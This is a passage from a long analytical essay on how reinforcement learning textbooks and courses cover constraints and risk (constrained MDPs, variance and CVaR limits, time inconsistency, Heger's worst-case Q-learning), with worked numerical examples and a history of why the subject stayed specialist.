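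Readers of Szepesvári already know about confidence bounds and could use an upper bound on the collision rate instead of on the reward. The number of trips needed depends heavily on which bound they choose. A simple bound based only on the fact that each trip has either zero or one collision would require about 1.5 million collision-free trips for the same confidence.

The manager may also want to know how bad a month could be. With 10,000 slow trips a month, the average is two collisions, and the chance of six or more is about 1.7%. A student can estimate this chance by simulating many months, or by including the month's collision count in the state and giving a reward of 1 when the count reaches six. The average collision rate alone isn't enough to determine it, and the standard learning algorithms don't estimate it unless someone sets them up to do so.

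### Misleading lessons

The lessons below are inferences from the books, schedules and assignments, not findings from tests of what students remember. The online Alberta courses are useful here because their assignments give model answers and explanations. (Copies of the two assignments below are on a site where a student reposted them.)

One false lesson students are likely to learn is that safety means choosing a large negative reward. In Coursera's *MoonShot Technologies*, an assignment from the last course, students write a reward function for a simulated lunar lander that starts with 100 units of fuel. The model answer gives −10,000 for a crash and one point for each unit of fuel left after a successful landing.

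Even with such a large penalty, an agent can score higher by crashing occasionally if it saves enough fuel. Suppose one policy always lands safely with 5 units of fuel left, for a score of 5. Another lands with 50 units left but crashes once in 300 attempts. Without discounting, the second policy averages about 16.5, so an agent that maximises reward would choose it. It would do so at any crash rate below about 1 in 223. The assignment asks students whether they penalised some crashes more than others, which is a good question, but it doesn't ask how many crashes their rewards would allow.

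The exercise is part of a sequence in which students can easily lose a limit stated in the original problem. According to its module list, Coursera's *A Complete Reinforcement Learning System (Capstone)* has students turn a written problem into an MDP, choose one of three algorithms and tune it. If the description said "at most one crash per thousand landings", the standard MDP would have no separate place for that number. Students do get one prompt to question this approach, a ten-minute discussion in Coursera's *Fundamentals of Reinforcement Learning* called "Is the reward hypothesis sufficient?".

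Students may also conclude that on-policy learning makes an agent cautious. Coursera's *Assignment 2* has them compare Q-learning with Expected Sarsa on the cliff, and explains that Expected Sarsa takes exploration into account and follows a safer path. This is correct for the cliff, where the danger comes from the agent's own random moves. However, the assignment compares the agents by total reward and maps the squares they visit in the last ten runs, and neither result shows how often they fall.

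On-policy learning would not make the warehouse robot more cautious, because each trip is a single decision and the choice of speed doesn't affect later trips. Sarsa and Q-learning may estimate different future rewards, but each adds the same future value to both speeds, so with accurate estimates they rank the speeds in the same order. The collision risk comes mainly from the warehouse rather than from random steps during the trip.

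A third false lesson is that exploration can only lose the agent reward. Falling off the cliff in the cliff-walking example does the agent no lasting harm, and regret measures only lost reward. These simplifications are fine for teaching algorithms, but a student who has seen only such exercises may not think to ask what happens when a robot can't restart. Szepesvári at least warns that his regret bounds become useless unless the MDP has a finite diameter.

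### Sound lessons

The books also contain good advice about safety, but much of it is in chapters that many students don't read. Sutton and Barto's main discussion of rewards that produce unwanted behaviour is in Chapter 17, and their best example of restricting actions is in Chapter 16. Students who stop at Chapter 10 learn that the available actions can depend on the state, but not why this matters for safety.

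Restricting actions would work very well for the warehouse robot. If the designer already knows that slow trips are safe enough, removing the fast option keeps the robot well within the limit during and after training. The robot then earns 4% less reward than it could under the best policy. Any standard algorithm can still choose its route or the order of its deliveries, as long as those choices don't increase the collision rate.

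Students can learn that reward design is difficult without reading Chapter 17. The lunar lander assignment says it isn't clear what the "best reward function" even means and asks only that the student's reward function behave reasonably in five test cases. Those cases check the reward for individual situations, so they don't show what policy an agent will learn from it. Training an agent with the student's reward function would be a much better test, but the rest of the capstone uses the course's own version of the lander environment.

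These students are also advised to use a simulator first. The lander assignment notes that training an agent from scratch on real rockets is impractical. For the warehouse robot, a simulator would avoid real collisions early in training. But it would need to represent people and traffic accurately, since a small error in modeling a rare event could multiply the real collision rate.

When Sutton and Barto say that simulators let agents explore without real damage, they also assume that the agent cannot act outside the simulation. An agent trained on a computer with internet access might affect other people's systems.

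### How quickly could a student catch up?

A teacher could reasonably reply that an introductory course should concentrate on foundations, because students who have them can learn about CMDPs quickly. Puterman's readers already know the linear program and need to add only one line to it. Readers of Sutton and Barto can estimate the collision rate with the same methods they use for reward, and can adjust the penalty after each trip with the same rule as for the two-speed machine. With a step size of 100, each collision raises the penalty by about 100 points and each trip without one lowers it by 0.1. Students who have read Chapter 13, which both the Alberta and Wisconsin courses assign, also know how to represent and train a policy that makes random choices. A good student could probably learn the basic constrained method in a week or two.

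But the student could apply this method correctly and still break the warehouse's rule during training. Suppose the robot already knows both collision rates and always chooses the better speed at the current penalty. If the penalty starts at zero, the robot goes fast until the penalty reaches 417, which takes about a thousand trips and five collisions. Starting at 500 would keep it slow for at least the first 800 trips. This change is easy, but the student has to realise that the rule applies to training trips and that the usual guarantee about long-run averages doesn't cover the first thousand trips.

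The argument that these books give students the foundations they need is therefore stronger for the mathematics than for recognising which problem needs solving. A short exercise could help with the second without displacing much of the course. In the cliff assignment, for example, students could plot falls as well as rewards, then look for a policy that falls at most once in a thousand runs and count the falls that happen during the search. Comparing the two graphs would show them, without any new algorithm, that reward and the number of falls measure different things.

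Some universities leave more of the material on safety to a later course. The University of Colorado Boulder offers *CSCA 5922*, "Reward Programming: Optimizing RL Efficiency and Safety", as part of a specialization in reinforcement learning. The course is an elective for master's students in computer science.

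## Which other textbooks teach constraints and risk in the main course?

Of three recent general textbooks, only Powell's *Reinforcement Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (2022) has headings about constraints and risk. It gives them about 23 of its 1,083 pages, roughly the share that Puterman gave them in 1994. The other two textbooks, one by Mannor, Mansour and Tamar and the other by Puterman and Chan, have no chapter title on either subject. The most detailed step-by-step teaching is in tutorials and monographs for people who already know some reinforcement learning.

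### What the general textbooks cover

Warren Powell of Princeton University writes mainly for people who want to model a real problem and solve it in software. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations* (Mannor, Mansour and Tamar, 2026) moves from planning with a known model to learning without one, in 14 chapters and 350 pages. According to its website, which has a free draft from November 2024, the book grew out of an advanced undergraduate course at Tel Aviv University and the Technion. Puterman's new book with Chan is 780 pages long, and Cambridge University Press presents it as the successor to the 1994 textbook.

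The last column of the table shows where each book's exercises are, whether or not any of them concern constraints or risk.

| Book | Place | Pages | Formulation, by heading | Exercises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell | Sections 2.1.12, 4.2.3, 4.3.1.2 | 61, 190, 195 (about 3) | Chance constraints | End of each chapter |
| Powell | Section 9.5.4 | 504 (about 1) | Constraints on decisions | End of chapter |
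| Powell | Section 13.3 | 714–725 (about 11) | Policies with modified constraints | End of chapter |
| Powell | Sections 19.3.1, 19.4.2 | 985–991, 994–996 (about 8) | Managing risk, evaluating risk-adjusted policies | End of chapter |
| Mannor and colleagues | No chapter title | – | – | On the book's website |
| Puterman and Chan | No chapter title | – | – | In each chapter |

A chapter list is weak evidence that a book omits a subject. Puterman's 1994 book covers constraints in a section of its chapter on average reward, so its chapter list would not show them. The new book also has a chapter on average reward and an appendix on linear programming, and either could cover constraints.

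In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, an early draft of the new book, Puterman and Chan (2022) introduce rewards and acknowledge that a reward could be a list of things instead of a number. Their example is a fantasy game in which an action brings a sword, a shield and a vial of magic potion. They then assign a value to each item and assume that the player is indifferent between collections with the same total value. A player who must carry at least one shield would not be indifferent, because no number of swords makes up for a missing shield. The example could introduce constraints, but at this point in the draft they use it to justify a single reward.

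The draft also says that randomised policies are unnecessary under most optimality criteria, though linear programming and some learning algorithms rely on them. With a limit on average cost, however, the best policy may have to be randomised, as in the two-speed machine example.

The natural place for constraints in the book by Mannor and colleagues is Chapter 8, on linear programming. The online course notes *Linear programming formulation* list constrained MDPs among the keywords of their chapter on the method.

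### Powell's adjustable constraints

Powell starts from the standard objective, the expected sum of rewards, but divides all methods for making decisions into four classes, only one of which uses value functions. He writes that value function approximations "usually do not work". Another class, the cost function approximation, makes each decision by solving a simple optimisation problem with adjustable parameters. Section 13.3 covers problems with these parameters in the constraints, using the examples of managing a blood supply and storing energy.

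In a made-up example of such a policy, a hospital needs 10 units of blood on nine days in ten and 14 on the tenth. The penalty is 1 point for each unused unit and 5 for each missing unit. The policy orders as little as possible under the constraint that the stock must be at least 10 units plus a buffer. The designer simulates many days with each buffer size and keeps the size with the best results.

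| Buffer | Average daily cost | Average cost on the worst 10% of days | Days with a shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 20 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | None |

If the designer judges by average cost, the best buffer is zero, which leaves the hospital four units short on one day in ten. The buffer is a setting that the designer adjusts to improve the score, not a safety constraint, so it protects patients only if the penalty for shortages is high enough. Here, a buffer of 4 would have a lower average cost than no buffer only if the penalty for each missing unit exceeded 9 points. With a CMDP constraint, by contrast, the client fixes the limit and the policy has to meet it.

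The table also suggests why a book organised like Powell's has room to cover risk, although this is an inference and not a reason he gives. To score a buffer by its worst days, the designer sorts the simulated costs and averages the top tenth. This doesn't require a Bellman equation, so CVaR's mathematical awkwardness causes little trouble when a policy has only one or two parameters. With thousands of parameters, the designer needs gradients, which are much harder to estimate.

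Powell covers risk in Chapter 19, on policies that plan ahead with a simplified model of the future. The chapter's headings list changes to the objective inside that model first and the evaluation of the resulting policies later. Separating the two is sensible because the model can be wrong. If the hospital's planning model leaves out the days that need 14 units, the policy will set a buffer of zero even when it plans for the worst 10% of days, and only a test against realistic demand will reveal the mistake.

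### A variance limit carried through

For students who know temporal-difference learning and policy gradients, the most explicit introduction to risk here is a set of tutorial slides, *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017). The slides begin with a picture of the return as a spread of outcomes, then cover variance, CVaR and exponential utility, in that order.

They start by showing how to measure the variance of a fixed policy. Let $V(s)$ be the mean return from state $s$ and $U(s)$ the mean of the squared return. Squaring "reward plus discounted remainder" gives a second Bellman equation, which they credit to Matthew Sobel:

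$$U(s) = r(s)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, V(s') + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

The variance is $U(s) - V(s)^2$. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per period and has a 10% chance of breaking permanently at the end of each one, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $V = 1 + 0.81V$, so $V$ is about 5.26. The second equation becomes $U = 1 + 1.62V + 0.729U$, so $U$ is about 35.2. The variance is about 7.5, and the standard deviation is about 2.7.

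A learner can estimate $U$ from experience in the same way as $V$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes the update

$$U(s) \leftarrow U(s) + \alpha\,\big[\, r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, V(s') + \gamma^2\, U(s') - U(s) \,\big]$$

This algorithm is a simplified version, using a table instead of features, of one that Petrik and Ghavamzadeh credit to Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor. Readers of Sutton and Barto's Chapter 6 would need only one more table of numbers to use it.

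Finding a policy with low variance is harder, because the choice with the lowest variance in a later state may increase the variance of the whole run. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to state A, which always gives a reward of 10, or to state B, where the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that gives 8 or 12 with equal probability. Taking 0 has no variance and the gamble has a variance of 4, so a method that improves one state at a time would take 0. But the total reward for the run would then be 10 or 0, with a variance of 25, compared with 2 if the agent took the gamble.

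Petrik and Ghavamzadeh therefore turn to policy gradients, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the whole policy at once. They maximise

$$V - \lambda\,\Gamma(\Lambda - \alpha)$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the return, $\alpha$ is now the limit on it, and $\Gamma$ is a penalty function. The algorithm runs the policy, observes the return $G$ and makes three updates:

$$\hat V \leftarrow \hat V + \zeta_2\,(G - \hat V)$$
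$$\hat\Lambda \leftarrow \hat\Lambda + \zeta_2\,(G^2 - \hat V^2 - \hat\Lambda)$$
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \zeta_1\,\big[\,G - \lambda\,\Gamma'(\hat\Lambda - \alpha)\,(G^2 - 2\hat V G)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{run} \mid \theta)$$

The gradient in the last line points in the direction that makes the observed run more likely. The expression in brackets is the run's score, which is just $G$ in an ordinary policy gradient method.

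Suppose an agent chooses between a steady job that pays 4 and a gamble that pays 12 or 0 with equal probability. If it gambles with probability $q$, the mean is $4 + 2q$ and the variance is $40q - 4q^2$. With a variance limit of 19, the best policy gambles half the time and averages 5 points. Let $\Gamma(z)$ be $z^2$ above the limit and zero below it, with $\lambda = 0.01$. If the agent currently gambles 75% of the time, the mean is 5.5 and the variance is 27.75.

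| Result of the run | Ordinary score | Score with the variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble pays 12 | 12 | 9.9 |
| Gamble pays 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady job pays 4 | 4 | 8.9 |

The gamble's average score falls from 6 to 4.95, while the steady job's rises from 4 to 8.9. The agent therefore learns to gamble less, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would make it gamble more. It settles at a $q$ of about 0.58 and a variance of 21.8, still above the limit. With $\lambda = 1$ the variance would be 19.03, so a fixed penalty can come close to the limit without quite meeting it.

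The shape of the penalty matters here. As with Puterman's variance criterion, a penalty simply proportional to the variance would never favour a mixture.

### Risk as a constraint, then as the objective

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) covers more risk measures and adjusts the multiplier during learning instead of fixing it. Its main constrained problem is to minimise an expected cost $J(\theta)$ while keeping a risk measure within a limit $\kappa$.

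Each round of the algorithm uses simulated or real runs to estimate three things: the gradient of the expected cost, the risk, and the gradient of the risk. Apart from a step that keeps $\theta$ within a permitted range, the updates are

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \zeta_1\,(\widehat{\mathrm{Risk}} - \kappa)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \zeta_2\,\big(\widehat{\nabla J} + \lambda\,\widehat{\nabla \mathrm{Risk}}\big)$$

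Prashanth and Fu motivate this with a commuter who has an early meeting and wants the trip to take less than an hour on at least 99% of days. Suppose the highway takes 30 minutes on 98% of days and 120 minutes on the other 2%, when there is an accident, while a back road always takes 40. The highway averages 31.8 minutes but takes more than an hour too often. The policy with the lowest average time that meets the commuter's requirement uses the highway on half of all days and averages 35.9 minutes.

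If accidents caused five-hour delays, the best policy would still take the highway half the time, because a chance constraint counts late arrivals but doesn't measure how late they are. A limit on CVaR would account for the length of the delay. But CVaR needs far more data, because an estimate for the worst 1% of days uses only one run in a hundred. Prashanth and Fu wrote that no reinforcement learning algorithm had yet combined provable convergence with a technique such as importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often and corrects for doing so.

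Section 6 of the monograph (24 pages) covers risk as a constraint, with limits on variance, CVaR or the probability of a bad outcome. Section 7 (25 pages) covers risk as the objective, replacing the expected cost with exponential cost, cumulative prospect theory (a model of how people distort probabilities) or coherent risk measures, which include CVaR and satisfy a set of consistency axioms.

Prashanth and Fu do not explain this order in their introduction. It makes sense for teaching, because a student can keep the familiar objective and add one limit that a client could state in plain language. The algorithms are simpler when risk is the objective, because minimising a risk measure directly requires no multiplier. Section 5, which gives the general templates and their convergence proofs, covers the risk objective before the risk constraint.

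Two points in the monograph are worth discussing in class. For evaluating a fixed policy, Prashanth and Fu go too far in saying that the non-monotone Bellman operator rules out a temporal-difference algorithm for the variance, since learning $U$ and $V$ together avoids the problem. They also update the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. Szepesvári criticised this arrangement in 2020, and it could leave the commuter switching between long spells on each road.

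### Monographs on expected-cost limits

None of this replaces a text on the CMDP itself, such as Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The book has 256 pages, and the first of its three parts would be enough for most courses. That part starts with discounted costs and sets up a linear program over occupation measures, Altman's term for state-action frequencies. It then covers dynamic programming, the Lagrangian, the dual program and the number of randomisations a policy needs. A similar chapter on average cost follows, then one on controlling a queue. Puterman's headings mention constraints only for average reward, so Altman's discounted chapter is probably the most useful one to add.

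The second part of Altman's book extends the theory to infinitely many states, and the third approximates infinite problems with finite ones. The publisher's description does not mention learning.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) covers learning in 116 pages. It begins with two methods that estimate a model: optimism, as in Szepesvári's book, and posterior sampling, in which the learner draws one plausible model at random and plans as if it were true. It then covers a policy gradient method with a multiplier. For each setting, it bounds the regret and analyses how far the learner exceeds the constraint, which Szepesvári's definition of regret leaves out.

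A common measure of violation after $T$ steps is

$$\text{Violation}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - d)$$

For the two-speed machine with a changing price, this measure was 6 after 1,000 periods. It shows harm during learning that a long-run average would hide. But later caution can offset earlier damage in this measure, which is reasonable for repair time and much less so for injuries.

Most of the monograph assumes an ergodic MDP, in which the learner can recover from its mistakes. The last chapter relaxes this to weakly communicating models, which still exclude the room with the locking door.

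### Has the subject moved into the core?

Powell's book partly teaches constraints and risk in the main course. Powell puts an asterisk on many sections that readers can skip the first time, but on none of the sections in the table. (The section on linear programming for dynamic programs has two asterisks.) However, a class that reads the book in order would reach risk only in the second-to-last chapter, after more than 980 pages, and no heading mentions a limit on expected cost. A reader could finish the book knowing about chance constraints and adjustable buffers but not about the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

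It is more surprising that none of the 14 chapters in the book by Mannor and colleagues is about risk, though a section or an exercise may still cover it. Mannor and Tamar helped develop both the temporal-difference method for variance and an early policy gradient method for risk, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the omission.

Three books are a small sample, and some other general texts have a subject closer to risk. For example, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Mark Rowland, is about learning the whole distribution of the return, which provides the information needed to calculate variance and CVaR. The three textbooks compared here have added mentions of constraints and risk and a few substantial sections, but no chapter on either. A teacher who wants CMDPs in a first course still has to add them, most easily in a linear programming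 chapter like the one in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations*.

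## Why did constraints stay a specialist subject?

The best-supported explanation is that a limit on average cost does not fit the state-by-state calculations most of these books teach. The separate origins of operations research and reinforcement learning also seem to have mattered. Cyrus Derman gave constraints a whole chapter in a 1970 textbook, 28 years before Sutton and Barto's first edition, so the cause was not a shortage of ideas.

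### The early work

Kallenberg lists average reward, additional constraints and applications as the three main topics of Derman's *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, and traces research on constrained problems back to the book's Chapter 7, "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints". In one such problem, a stock manager wants to minimize total cost while keeping shortages below a given number. Derman showed that unichain models always have an optimal policy with fixed probabilities.

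Multichain models took longer. Derman remarked on page 84 of his book that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of one of the linear programs for these models. In 1976 Arie Hordijk moved to Leiden University and suggested linear programming as a thesis topic to Kallenberg, his first doctoral student there. The two published a satisfactory treatment in 1979, for problems without constraints. Kallenberg's 1980 thesis became his 1983 monograph. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* presented the algorithm for constrained problems in 1984, 14 years after Derman's book and 14 years before Sutton and Barto's.

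By the mid-1990s, researchers had also developed the theory for discounted rewards. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much the agent randomises in any run. A policy with fixed probabilities, by contrast, may have to randomise infinitely often.

It is harder to tell how much of this reached computer scientists. Several of the main papers appeared in operations research journals. Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* has only 29 citations in Scopus, although a four-page paper about one difficulty might not attract many in any field. Puterman's book is a better test, because Sutton and Barto knew it. They list it on page 14 among the excellent modern treatments of dynamic programming, and they base their discussion of value iteration on a 1978 paper that Puterman co-wrote. Readers who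 followed their recommendation could have found the constrained linear program in Section 8.9.

Computer scientists were slow to use constraints in reinforcement learning. The overview table in García and Fernández's 2015 survey lists four works under the constrained criterion, all from 2006 to 2012. One is Moldovan and Abbeel's safe exploration method, which uses linear programming over state-action frequencies.

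### Why a limit on an average breaks the recursion

Sutton and Barto write (p. 86) that almost all reinforcement learning methods fit a pattern they call generalised policy iteration. These methods improve the policy one state at a time, which no longer works when a constraint limits an average, because the best choice in one state then depends on the choices in others.

Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to state A or state B. In either state it can play safe and earn nothing, or take a risk that fails with probability 0.2. Allowing for failures, the risk earns 10 points on average in A and 2 in B. The overall probability of failure may not exceed 0.1. If the agent takes the risk with probability $a$ in A and $b$ in B, the problem is

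$$\max_{a,b} \; 5a + b \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.1a + 0.1b \le 0.1$$

The best plan is to always take the risk in A and never in B. It earns 5 points on average and uses the whole allowance for failure.

If the agent replans with the same limit after the coin has sent it to A, it can take the risk only half the time, because the risk fails with probability 0.2 and the limit is 0.1. It would also take the risk half the time in B. Replanning reduces its average earnings from 5 points to 3, while the overall probability of failure stays at 0.1. An agent that is not allowed to randomise would never take the risk after replanning, and would earn nothing.

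The best plan also depends on how likely the agent was to reach each state:

| Probability of reaching A | Takes the risk in A | Takes the risk in B | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Always | One time in three | 3 |
| 0.5 | Always | Never | 5 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% of the time | Never | 5 |

An agent in A knows it is in A, but it also needs to know the odds of the coin toss to choose its action. Two of the three plans are also random. A table with one best action for each state, the result a student of Q-learning expects, can represent only the middle row.

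One of two ways to restore the recursion is to subtract a penalty for each failure. With a fair coin, any penalty between 10 and 50 points makes the risk worthwhile in A but not in B, so the agent can treat each state separately. The range is this wide only because a plan without randomness happens to meet the limit exactly. If the probability of reaching A is 0.8, the penalty must be exactly 50, and the agent in A is then indifferent between the two actions.

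The other way is to change the limit as the agent moves. Let $V(s, d)$ be the best average reward from state $s$ when the probability of failure from there on may not exceed $d$. Then

$$V(\text{start}, d) = \max_{\frac{1}{2} d_A + \frac{1}{2} d_B \,\le\, d} \Big[ \tfrac{1}{2} V(A, d_A) + \tfrac{1}{2} V(B, d_B) \Big]$$

With $d = 0.1$, the best division gives A an allowance of 0.2 and B an allowance of 0. An agent that arrives in A with an allowance of 0.2 has no reason to change its plan. But it now needs a value for every combination of state and allowance. To divide the allowance, it also needs the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner doesn't have.

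Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove general versions of both repairs for long-run averages. They start from Haviv's example, in which a process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent chooses between a region that pays 10 dollars per step and one that pays 20 but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. An agent that starts at the choice can take the 20 dollars. An agent that starts one step earlier must take the 10, because taking the 20 would raise its expected share to 15%. The uncontrollable region uses up part of the allowance and leaves a limit of 5% at the choice.

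A limit can also become far too loose. In another of their examples, a person with a small chance of winning a lottery wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. The best plan without a win stays below that limit, so the winner can exceed it while the average across both outcomes stays within 30%. The less likely the win, the more time the winner can spend broke. If the chance is below one in eleven, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings.

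Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. For the coin toss, that could mean a separate limit of 0.1 in each state, which would make replanning harmless but reduce the average reward to 3. The better choice depends on what the limit is for. A company with a thousand such agents may care only about total failures, while a person standing next to the agent in A would want the limit to apply there.

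A teacher who introduces limits on averages has to explain both the extra constraint in the linear program and why a plan that was best at the start can look wrong halfway through. Economists call this second problem time inconsistency.

Strict limits are easier to handle than limits on an average. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) shows how to turn a problem in which a discounted loss must stay below a set value with probability 1 into a standard MDP. Researchers were still working on recursions for average limits much later. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) derives one for deterministic policies and a fixed starting state.

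### Do the books leave out what doesn't fit?

If technical fit is the reason, the books should teach limits that preserve the recursion and omit those that break it, and they mostly do. Sutton and Barto, Szepesvári and Bertsekas teach limits on single actions, states or predictable runs, under which the best action never depends on states the agent didn't reach. Only Puterman clearly teaches limits on averages, and he solves for all states at once with a linear program.

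Szepesvári also mentions the mathematical difficulty when he chooses the expected discounted reward, as does Bertsekas when he notes the lack of a constrained version of policy iteration. Neither explains why a textbook omits CMDPs, but both describe an obstacle to adding them.

The explanation doesn't account for the missing headings on exponential utility, which has a simple recursion when rewards are not discounted, or on constraints with discounted rewards, which are easier to handle than those with average rewards. Puterman may have left out the second heading because he followed Derman, who also put constraints together with state-action frequencies, but that is an inference.

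### What Sutton and Barto say about their choices

Sutton and Barto say on page xiv that their selection of material reflects their interest in "inexpensive model-free methods that should scale well to large applications". They also say they made no attempt to cover the whole field, and they apologise for leaving out most recent contributions. The preface doesn't mention constraints, so any link between this interest and their absence is an inference.

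The preference for methods that work without a complete model does count against the constrained linear program, which needs one. On page 87, Sutton and Barto write that linear programming becomes impractical with about a hundredth as many states as dynamic programming can handle. They say dynamic programming can handle millions of states, which would limit linear programming to tens of thousands. In 1983, Kallenberg had listed the advantages of linear programming as widely available software, sensitivity analysis and the ability to handle additional constraints. Sutton and Barto compare the methods only on computation and guarantees of convergence, where linear programming has few advantages.

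But they don't apply their preference strictly. They give a chapter to dynamic programming, which also needs a complete model, and about 80 pages to psychology and neuroscience. The second edition also adds a section on average reward, the setting in which Derman and Puterman teach constraints. By then, a learner could enforce a limit without a model, using a policy gradient and an adjustable penalty. The stated scope is therefore a good explanation for the 1998 edition but a weaker one for the 2018 edition.

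### Two fields with different goals

Sutton and Barto trace reinforcement learning to two main lines of work, on trial-and-error learning in animals and on optimal control. They say people were slow to connect control with learning (p. 14). They can't be sure why, but think the main cause was probably that the disciplines were separate and had different goals. They also suggest that researchers saw dynamic programming as an off-line calculation that needed an accurate model.

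Small misunderstandings may have added to the delay. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), mentioned in a footnote that dynamic programming could apply where a calculation had a closed analytic form. Sutton and Barto suggest on page 89 that the footnote may have led AI researchers to think the method was largely irrelevant to them.

Richard Bellman published his book on dynamic programming in 1957. Sutton and Barto date the full integration of dynamic programming with online learning to Chris Watkins's work in 1989, 32 years later. A similar delay after Derman's 1970 book would have brought constraints into reinforcement learning around 2002. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the distance between the fields explains the treatment of constraints in the first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook (1998) better than in the second (2018).

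The books fit this explanation reasonably well. Puterman comes from operations research and teaches constraints on averages. Bertsekas writes for control engineers as well as computer scientists and teaches the constraints engineers need in model predictive control. Sutton and Barto came from a project on adaptive networks, and they wrote in their first-edition preface that they took the viewpoint of artificial intelligence and engineering. Szepesvári fits less well, because he co-wrote a book on adaptive control before his 2010 textbook.

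A. Harry Klopf's influence on the project's origins may also help explain the missing constraints, though the evidence is thin. Klopf, to whom Sutton and Barto dedicate their book, thought researchers gave too much importance to systems that seek equilibrium, such as a body regulating its temperature. He argued that the key to intelligence was systems that try to maximise something. Keeping a quantity within safe bounds is closer to what he was arguing against. But he was writing about intelligence, not safety, and an agent in a CMDP still maximises its reward.

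### Games and penalties

Five of the eight case studies in Sutton and Barto's second edition are about games: backgammon, checkers, *Jeopardy!*, Atari video games and Go. Losing a practice game does no damage, so researchers who work mainly on games have little need to limit failures. On page 469, Sutton and Barto say that designing a reward can be easy when the goal is a high score in a well-defined game.

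The focus on games was probably not the main reason, because safety received more attention when the case studies were more about games. Sutton and Barto's textbook added safety to its list of open problems only in the 2018 edition, which includes AlphaGo and Atari but drops the elevators and mobile phone channels. Bertsekas also teaches several kinds of hard limit, even though his leading example is AlphaZero.

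There is better evidence that constraints stayed a specialist subject because people believed penalties could replace them. Sutton and Barto give the reward hypothesis a prominent place, and Szepesvári thought the scalarization fallacy was common enough to name. The coin-toss example shows why the fallacy is easy to believe, because a wide range of penalties gives exactly the right plan when the coin is fair.

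However, Sutton and Barto list hard and soft constraints among the possible remedies on page 477, which suggests they did not think penalties were always enough. It is also hard to tell whether authors left out constraints because they thought penalties were enough, or used penalties in their examples because they had no room for constraints.

### Did the learning algorithms come too late?

Sutton and Barto could only teach algorithms that already existed when they wrote. Most of the dates below come from García and Fernández's survey, which includes two early ways of making a learner more cautious. Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier gave more weight to unexpectedly bad results, and Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki took account of the probability of entering an error state. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced later, trains a neural network in small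 steps, each meant to keep the expected cost within its limit.

| Year | Learning method or textbook | What the method controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains | Long-run average cost |
| 1994 | Heger's worst-case Q-learning | Worst outcome |
| 1998 | Sutton and Barto, first edition | |
| 2002 | Mihatsch and Neuneier | Unexpectedly bad results |
| 2005 | Geibel and Wysotzki | Probability of an error state |
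| 2010 | Szepesvári | |
| 2012 | Moldovan and Abbeel | Chance of being able to return |
| 2017 | Constrained policy optimisation | Expected cost |
| 2018 | Sutton and Barto, second edition | |

Heger's algorithm would have been easy to include in 1998. It changes one line of Q-learning:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big( \hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') \Big)$$

The estimate starts high and can only go down, so it permanently reflects the worst outcome the agent has experienced. After a single fall, the delivery robot would value the stair route at −890 and always prefer the corridor. Gaskett's experiment showed that the method can be far too pessimistic, but it fits easily into a chapter on Q-learning. Textbooks can't have left it out because it was invented too late.

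For limits on expected cost, however, an introductory book in 1998 had no widely used learning algorithm to present, and the 1991 method guarantees only long-run performance. Timing is a weaker excuse for the second edition of Sutton and Barto, published in 2018. They were evidently willing to add very recent work, since the book covers AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, after constrained policy optimisation had appeared.

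Textbook writers could still have judged that the theory wasn't settled, because specialists disagreed as late as 2020 about whether a common type of constrained algorithm converges to an optimal policy. This reason has weakened, but the recent general textbooks still have no chapter on constrained Markov decision processes.

### The case for a second course

Leaving constraints to a second course is a reasonable teaching decision. Most constrained methods solve ordinary MDPs repeatedly, so students need to learn ordinary MDPs first. They also need Lagrange multipliers and policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. Sutton and Barto teach these policies in Chapter 13, after the ten chapters they recommend for a one-semester course. Students who met CMDPs right after those ten chapters would not yet have a convenient way to represent the solutions.

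The time-consistency problem is another reason to teach constraints later. Students who have just learned that an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it reaches may be confused by an exception a few weeks later, and they can better understand why the rule fails after using it for a whole course.

This argument justifies keeping the treatment of constraints short, but not omitting it. Sutton and Barto give a short treatment of another topic in Section 17.3, on problems where the agent can't observe the full state. In about four pages, they explain what would have to change and give the formula for one popular approach, then say that this approach scales poorly and that they don't recommend it for artificial intelligence. A similar outline of CMDPs could fit on one page, with a definition, a small example such as the coin toss and a reference to Altman's book, so that students who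 never took the second course would at least know the problem exists.

### Ranking the explanations

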